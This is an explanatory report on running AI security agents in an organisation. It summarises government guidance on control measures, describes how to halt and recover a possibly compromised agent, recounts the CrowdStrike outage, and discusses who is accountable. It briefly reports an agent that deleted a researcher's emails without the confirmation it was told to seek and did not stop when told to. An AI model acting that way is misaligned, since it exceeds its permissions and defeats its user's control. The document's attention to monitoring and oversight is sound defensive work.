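Experiments have had mixed results on whether people work better alone after using AI. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after having access to AI help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who did more of their own reasoning improved more. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of cybersecurity tasks, participants who began with a language model did better when they later worked alone. But some gave up correct answers when the model was confidently wrong. A model may therefore help beginners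 learn if they keep reasoning for themselves.

A SOC can check whether analysts' skills are declining by having each analyst investigate some cases without the agent and recording the results. Encouraging them to practise isn't enough. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that an aviation regulator encouraged pilots to practise but didn't measure whether they did. It proposes giving teams a checking tool in random order and testing their unaided detection over time, which would help distinguish lost skill from changes in the work.

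### What the governments recommend

Two sets of official guidance cover agents in operation. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Britain's NCSC followed with its interim advice on 20 August. The table applies their main measures to head office.

| Measure | Example | What it prevents |
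|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | The agent can end sessions but has no command for revoking the issuing certificate | A wrong judgement causing the worst kinds of damage |
| Short-lived credentials | Its access to the mail server expires after an hour | A thief using stolen credentials next week |
| Isolation | It runs on a separate machine and can reach only listed systems | A compromised agent spreading malware or sending mail to strangers |
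| Monitoring | Another system records every command, and the agent can't edit the record | Mistakes continuing unnoticed |
| Rapid halt | One switch cuts its network access and its link to the language model | Damage continuing while people look for the cause |

None of these measures replaces the others. An agent with short-lived credentials can still lock the wrong account before they expire, and monitoring only helps if somebody can act on what it detects.

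The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also recommend cutting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and being able to restore an earlier version. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC suggests running an agent during office hours before letting it work nights and weekends. A proxy can add credentials to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds them and can't leak them, which also makes recovery easier.

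Both sets of advice treat written instructions as insufficient. The NCSC warns that a long-running agent can lose an important instruction when software shortens its record of earlier work. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her emails without confirmation and didn't stop when she told it to.

The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out agents that read mail logs and lock accounts, which is much of the work defence agents are meant to do. The NCSC's advice is less restrictive, because it tells organisations to match their controls to the autonomy they need. This advice is provisional, and the NCSC expects good practice to change as the evidence improves.

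### Why stopping the agent can do harm

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping an agent is itself a defensive decision and, like any other, has side effects.

An agent may be halfway through a change when someone stops it. If it is moving the office's mail to a reserve server and has closed the old route but not yet opened the new one, stopping it cuts off the depot. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the agent open the new route first and record each step before taking it.

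Stopping the agent also leaves the network with less protection. Its temporary blocks expire, so the thief may get back in after ten minutes. People would need about 67 hours, or more than eight full shifts, to read the 1,010 daily alerts from the earlier illustration at 4 minutes each. Head office needs fixed rules that can take over at once, keep existing blocks in place and send the most serious alerts to analysts.

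Finally, if an attacker has taken over the agent, head office must replace every key and password that the agent held or could read. Until then, the attacker can use them without the agent.

The right way to stop an agent depends on what has gone wrong. If it has mistaken a software update for malware, an analyst can forbid new actions and let it finish or reverse the current one. If an attacker may control the agent, the analyst should cut it off immediately and accept the half-finished changes, because the attacker could be directing its next step. Turner reports that, besides ending the program, the organisation may have to block the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Commands already sent to a firewall will still run.

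An attacker who can't control the agent may try to get it switched off, for instance by provoking false alarms just before the real attack. The fixed rules should therefore start automatically whenever the agent stops.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest failure of a defensive tool so far involved conventional software, not an AI agent. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small settings file for Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, Falcon expected 20 input fields and the file provided 21. When Falcon tried to read the extra field, it crashed Windows.

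CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft, and airlines, hospitals and banks had lost essential systems. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others couldn't run long enough to download the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file, often by hand. Encrypted disks also required a recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too.

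CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the program, but it sent settings files to everyone at once. It now releases these files in stages and gives customers more control over them. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the computers it affected and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Head office should introduce a new version of its agent in the same way, first on a few laptops and last on the mail server. A crash is obvious within minutes, but an agent that has begun to dismiss real attacks as false alarms may look normal for weeks, so each stage needs simulated attacks as well as time. Going back to the previous version restores the agent but doesn't undo what the newer one did, such as revoking a certificate.

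Staged release also delays protection against new attacks, so security companies like to send updates everywhere quickly. For an urgent update, each stage can last minutes instead of days, and even stages that short would have caught CrowdStrike's error.

### Getting messages moving again

After stopping an agent that may have been under an attacker's control, head office could recover in this order:

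1. Withdraw the agent's access and save its logs and memory before anyone restarts it.
2. Phone the depot and switch to a manual procedure for orders.
3. Start the fixed rules and assign people to the serious alerts.
4. List everything the agent changed, then complete or reverse each change, starting with those that block essential messages.
5. Issue new keys and certificates from a machine that the agent could not reach.
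6. Reopen the normal channel and compare the orders sent during the incident with the depot's own records.
7. Bring the agent back in an advice-only role, and restore its authority in stages.

Head office should replace keys before it reopens the normal channel, because a thief who still holds a valid key could sign orders as soon as the channel reopens. If there are 200 certificates to replace at 6 minutes each, the work takes 20 hours. Head office should start with the ten people who sign release orders, whose certificates take one hour to replace.

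Step 2 works only if the phone call doesn't depend on the damaged network. Many office phones run over the same network as the computers, and nobody can open a contact list stored on a crashed server. Head office and the depot should each keep a printed list of numbers and a mobile phone that doesn't use the office's accounts. Depot staff also need a way to check who is calling, since a thief who has read a month of mail knows the names and the routine. They can hang up, call back on the printed number, and ask for a code word that the two offices agreed on in person. Both offices should rehearse this at least once a year.

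A vehicle could use a second radio with separate keys. If the enemy jams both radios, the crew has to rely on written orders that specify which channels to keep open and when to switch off the agent.

### Relying on an agent without trusting it

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) argue in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity Is a Double-Edged Sword* that people should not trust AI with cybersecurity tasks, if trust means delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done. An attacker can change how an AI system behaves while leaving few signs, and a system that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did in tests, so past success is a poor reason to stop monitoring it.

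Instead, they propose relying on the system while monitoring it. The organisation should develop and train its models in-house, including training them to withstand attacks, and keep a copy of the system in a controlled environment. It can then compare the working system with the copy to detect changes in the working system's behaviour.

Dotterrer and colleagues regard a lack of trust as an obstacle to using agents well. They use "trust" to mean an operator's justified confidence, based on understanding what the agent does and why. An operator needs that understanding to decide whether to intervene, so this kind of trust supports monitoring and doesn't replace it.

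Supervision is harder when jamming cuts a vehicle's link. Nobody outside can compare the vehicle's agent with a copy, approve its actions or stop it, and the crew may not understand it. Until the jamming ends, the commander is trusting the agent in the sense that Taddeo and colleagues reject.

Some controls can be on board the vehicle. A simple program on a separate chip can reject any command outside a fixed list and limit the number of blocks per hour. The crew can have a physical switch to turn the agent off. A copy of the agent could run beside the original, but it would need extra computing power and share the original's flaws. Short-lived credentials offer less protection in a vehicle than in an office because they must last for the whole mission.

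The argument for relying on a monitored agent therefore holds where somebody can watch it and intervene. Where links are cut, the same reasoning supports giving the agent only the powers whose misuse the commander could accept even if unable to stop it.

### Who answers for a mistake

A head of security interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked whether the analyst, the security operations centre manager, the chief information security officer or the vendor is responsible when a model errs. The agent itself can't pay compensation, lose a job or explain itself to a court. Dotterrer and colleagues find that existing legal and policy frameworks, written for human decision-makers, don't settle how to assign responsibility for an agent's autonomous actions.

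Both sets of government guidance require organisations to assign this responsibility in advance. The NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for an agent's activity in higher-risk uses.

The organisation that runs the agent should answer to outsiders for what it does. If head office's agent cuts off a hospital that was waiting for medicine, the hospital has no contract with the company that made the model and no way to study the agent's logs. Inside head office, responsibility should fall on whoever could have prevented the mistake. The manager who let the agent revoke certificates without approval is responsible for that decision. An analyst is responsible for approving a request if it included the evidence and there was time to read it. If the analyst missed an error while judging 300 requests at 96 seconds each, whoever set that workload is responsible.

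Suppliers should answer for defects, but contracts often limit what they pay. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, claiming that the outage had cost it more than $500 million. CrowdStrike had already argued that its contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. Before installing an agent, an organisation should find out how much of such a loss it would have to bear.
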